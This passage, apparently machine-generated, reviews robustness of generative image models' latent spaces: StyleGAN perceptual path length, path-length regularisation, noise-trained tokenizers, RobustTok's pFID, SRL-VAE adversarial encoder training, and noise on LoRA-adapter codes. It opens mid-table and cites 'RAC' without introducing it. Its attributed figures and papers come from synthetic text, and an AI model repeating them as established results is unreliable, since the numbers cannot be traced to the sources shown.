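| Traditional, with mapping network | Z | 896.2 | 902.0 | 170.29 |
| Traditional, with mapping network | W | 324.5 | 212.2 | 6.52 |
| Style-based, without noise inputs | W | 446.2 | 376.6 | 3.61 |
| StyleGAN, final version | W | 234.0 | 195.9 | 3.79 |

The clearest comparison is within the traditional generator with a mapping network. Its paths in Z and W join the same pairs of faces, so the minimum possible path length is the same in both spaces. The path length in Z is still 2.8 times as high, so the images along those paths must take longer detours or change more abruptly.

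The two scores can rank generators differently. The style-based generator without noise inputs separates attributes far better than the traditional generator without a mapping network, but its whole-path length is worse (446.2 against 412.0).

In W, perceptual path length is lower when measured at the ends of the paths than along them. Karras and colleagues expected this, because a straight line in W can cross regions that the mapping network never produces and that the generator handles badly. An attacker who can edit W directly can also reach these regions.

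The same study comes closest to testing the trade-off. During training, Karras and colleagues built some images from two codes, switching from one to the other partway through the generator. They stress-tested the trained generators with up to four random codes per image. With four codes, the FID was 17.41 without this training and 9.03 when 90% of the training images used two codes. Path length rose from 200.5 to 234.0, while separability changed only from 3.54 to 3.79.

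The generator thus became more tolerant of one disturbance and, on average, more sensitive to another. But the stress test used random mixing, and the study doesn't report repeated training runs for this comparison.

### Average and worst-case sensitivity

If the codes have a spread of 1 in every direction, the path length is roughly twice the sum of the squared gains, measured in VGG16 features instead of pixels and averaged over the code space. Under this definition, better disentanglement means lower average sensitivity, so finding the two together is not evidence for or against a trade-off.

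The worst case can get worse even as path length falls. Suppose a generator has a gain of 1 in all 512 directions at some point, so the squared gains add up to 512. A second generator has a gain of 10 in one direction and 0.5 in the other 511, so its squared gains add up to about 228. The second has less than half the path length, but an attacker who finds the steep direction can change its output ten times as much with the same small step.

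*OOGAN* (2019) raises two other objections to path length. It can't show whether a smooth change mixes several factors, and it gives the best possible score to a coordinate that has no effect on the image. The second problem also makes an empty VAE code look robust.

A worst-case version of path length would also need a more reliable image distance than VGG16 features. In *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics*, Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026) searched the latent spaces of later StyleGAN models for images that change a classifier's decision. They warn that distances based on ordinary classifier features share those classifiers' weaknesses, so the search can find images that fool the network without a meaningful visible change. They use features from adversarially trained networks instead. Their searches are deliberate, but they aim to change a classifier's decision,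 so they don't show how much a small latent step can change the image itself.

### Training for an even response

Karras and colleagues suggested using path length as a training penalty, and their next model, StyleGAN2, has one. Its path length regularisation minimises

average of ( ‖Jᵀy‖ − a )²,

where J is the Jacobian of the generator with respect to the code in W, y is an image of random Gaussian noise, and a is a running average of ‖Jᵀy‖ during training.

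The path length score depends only on the average squared gain, but this penalty also depends on how unequal the gains are. ‖Jᵀy‖ varies by about 3% from one random y to the next if all 512 gains are equal, but by about 75% if one gain dominates. The penalty therefore pushes the gains towards equality, which minimizes the largest gain for a given sum of squares.

This penalty should improve latent robustness but doesn't guarantee it. It is an average over the codes that occur in training, so the generator's output can still change sharply around codes that are rare in training. It also doesn't favour any particular axes, because rotating the code leaves the gains unchanged. Neither StyleGAN study searches for the worst small change to a code. A simple way to find out how much the penalty helps would be to compute the largest gain at many codes in generators trained with and without it.

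### Decoders that have to cope with errors

The decoder of a latent diffusion model receives slightly wrong codes even without an attack, and Li and colleagues found that it performs poorly on them if it was trained with almost no noise.

Yang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Denoising Makes Good Tokenizers*, trained a decoder to rebuild clean images from heavily corrupted codes. (A tokenizer, in this field, is the encoder and decoder together.) They replaced each code z with

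z′ = (1 − τ)z + τγη,

where η is standard normal noise, γ sets its strength, and τ is a random number between 0 and 1. Blending corrupts the code more than adding noise does. If the codes have a spread of 1 and γ = 1, the noise outweighs the code in half of all blends, while τη added to an intact code never does. In their tests, blending gave better results than adding.

They then trained two generators, MAR and SiT, to produce codes for ImageNet photographs. With γ = 3, noise training lowered MAR's FID from 3.31 to 2.77 and SiT's from 6.97 to 5.56. Masking parts of the image during tokenizer training improved both slightly further.

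Yang and colleagues found that the improvement comes mainly from the encoder, rather than from a more robust decoder. In one test, they trained the noise-trained tokenizer's decoder further on clean codes. The decoder became worse at recovering images from noisy codes, yet the FID of their larger MAR model improved from 1.43 to 1.35. In another, they kept an existing encoder fixed and trained only its decoder on noisy codes, and the FID got worse by 0.1 to 0.3.

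Both tests show a trade-off between noise tolerance and image quality when the encoder stays the same. A linear example suggests why. If a code has variance 1 and the noise has variance 0.25, the decoder with the lowest squared error multiplies the noisy code by 1/1.25 = 0.8. Given a clean code, this decoder produces an image with 80% of the correct contrast. The noise in these experiments was random rather than adversarial. Yang and colleagues show the decoders' tolerance only through sample images and report no disentanglement score.

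### Swapping entries in a discrete code

Some generators use codes made of entries from a fixed list, called a codebook, and predict the entries one after another. They are trained to predict each entry from the correct earlier ones, but when generating they have to use their own earlier predictions, so mistakes accumulate.

In *Robust Latent Matters*, Qiu, Li and colleagues (2025) imitated these mistakes by replacing random entries with others nearby in the codebook. Their robustness score, pFID, is the average FID of the decoded images over 15 settings, in which they replaced 50% to 90% of the entries. They also trained a tokenizer, RobustTok, with such swaps. Its closest comparison is XQGAN, which has a codebook of the same size.

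| Tokenizer | Reconstruction FID | pFID | FID of generated images |
|---|---|---|---|
| XQGAN, 4,096 entries | 0.91 | 6.98 | 13.58 |
| RobustTok, 4,096 entries | 1.02 | 2.28 | 9.47 |

RobustTok reconstructs clean images slightly less well, but it copes much better with swapped entries and leads to better generated images.

Qiu and colleagues say that pFID predicts the quality of generated images better than reconstruction FID does, but their scores for 11 tokenizers with the same generator only partly support this. The rank correlation with the FID of generated images is about 0.68 for pFID and 0.71 for reconstruction FID. When the generator uses guidance, a method of steering images towards the requested class, pFID does better (0.72 against 0.53). With so few tokenizers, neither comparison is firm. The swaps are random, and they don't report a disentanglement score.

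Researchers have deliberately searched such code spaces. For example, in *Latent Transfer Attack*, Shaar, Shaulov and colleagues (2026) optimised codes for Stable Diffusion's VAE, but their aim was to fool image classifiers while keeping the pixel changes small.

### Adversarial training with a frozen decoder

In *Enhancing Variational Autoencoders with Smooth Robust Latent Encoding*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned only the encoder of Stable Diffusion's VAE, using deliberate attacks on the input image. For each training image, they used ten PGD steps to find a change of at most 8/255 per pixel that spoiled the reconstruction. The encoder then learned to give the attacked image a code that decodes to the original. An "originality loss" kept the codes of clean images close to their old values, so existing diffusion models could still use them.

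They present the resulting model, SRL-VAE, as the first adversarial training method designed for VAEs, although Cemgil and colleagues had trained encoders on attacked images in 2020. They also claim it improves both fidelity and robustness. On 5,000 COCO photographs, clean reconstructions scored as follows.

| Model | PSNR | SSIM | LPIPS (lower is better) | FID (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
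| Original VAE | 23.68 | 0.74 | 0.14 | 8.79 |
| SRL-VAE | 24.46 | 0.76 | 0.15 | 7.92 |
| SRL-VAE without the originality loss | 26.55 | 0.78 | 0.23 | 15.46 |

The fidelity claim holds for three of the four scores, but LPIPS gets slightly worse. Some of the gain may come from the fine-tuning itself, since the comparison doesn't include an encoder that received the same extra training on clean images. A diffusion model trained on the new codes performed about the same as one trained on the old codes (FID 91.27 against 91.54).

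The robustness gains are much larger. PhotoGuard adds an adversarial perturbation to a picture to stop others from editing it with a diffusion model. When Lee and colleagues compared edits of protected and unprotected copies of the same images, the FID was 221.1 with the original VAE and 68.4 with SRL-VAE. This robustness weakens the protection for the pictures' owners. However, the protection may have been designed for the original encoder, in which case a perturbation optimised against SRL-VAE's encoder could disrupt the edits more.

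Increasing robustness further still involved a trade-off. Weakening the originality loss improved the reconstruction of perturbed images, but removing it nearly doubled the FID of clean images compared with the original VAE.

This result is also relevant to latent robustness because the decoder was frozen. Every code still decodes to the same image, so the encoder became harder to attack without making the decoder more sensitive at any given code. The new encoder might place some images at codes where the decoder is more sensitive, but the originality loss limits how far the codes can move. Lee and colleagues did not attack the codes directly or report a disentanglement score.

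### Noise scaled to the spread of the codes

Grävinghoff, Wehmeyer and colleagues (2026), in *Adapters as Data*, scaled random noise to the spread of the codes, much as the test of RAC did, but for an unusual kind of data. A LoRA adapter is a small set of extra weights that adjusts a large model, in this case so that a diffusion model draws one particular face. Grävinghoff and colleagues trained an autoencoder to compress these adapters from 99,648 numbers to 79,872. They then added the noise either to the latent code or directly to the adapter's weights:

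z′ = z + α · s · η,

where s is the overall standard deviation of the space they were disturbing.

At α = 0.5, the faces from both disturbed weights and disturbed codes were still recognisable. At 0.75, most of the faces from disturbed weights had turned into texture, while those from disturbed codes remained recognisable. At 1.0, the disturbed codes tended to produce distorted or different faces, and the disturbed weights produced only noise. Grävinghoff and colleagues judged this from the rendered faces, without a numerical score. The latent space became more tolerant than the weight space even though they trained the autoencoder only to reconstruct, with nothing to encourage disentanglement. They report no disentanglement score.

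However, the codes vary much more in some directions than in others, which a single standard deviation can't capture. The 256 directions with the most variance hold 40.9% of the total but receive only about 0.3% of the noise, because the noise is spread evenly over all 79,872 directions. In those 256 directions, even the noise at α = 1 is only about 9% of the codes' typical spread.

Random noise at α = 0.75 left the faces recognisable, but an attacker would aim the change rather than spread it so evenly. The noise has a length of about 0.75 × √79,872 × s, or 212s, while two random adapters' codes are at most about 400s apart on average. A deliberate change of the same length could therefore move the code more than halfway to another person's.
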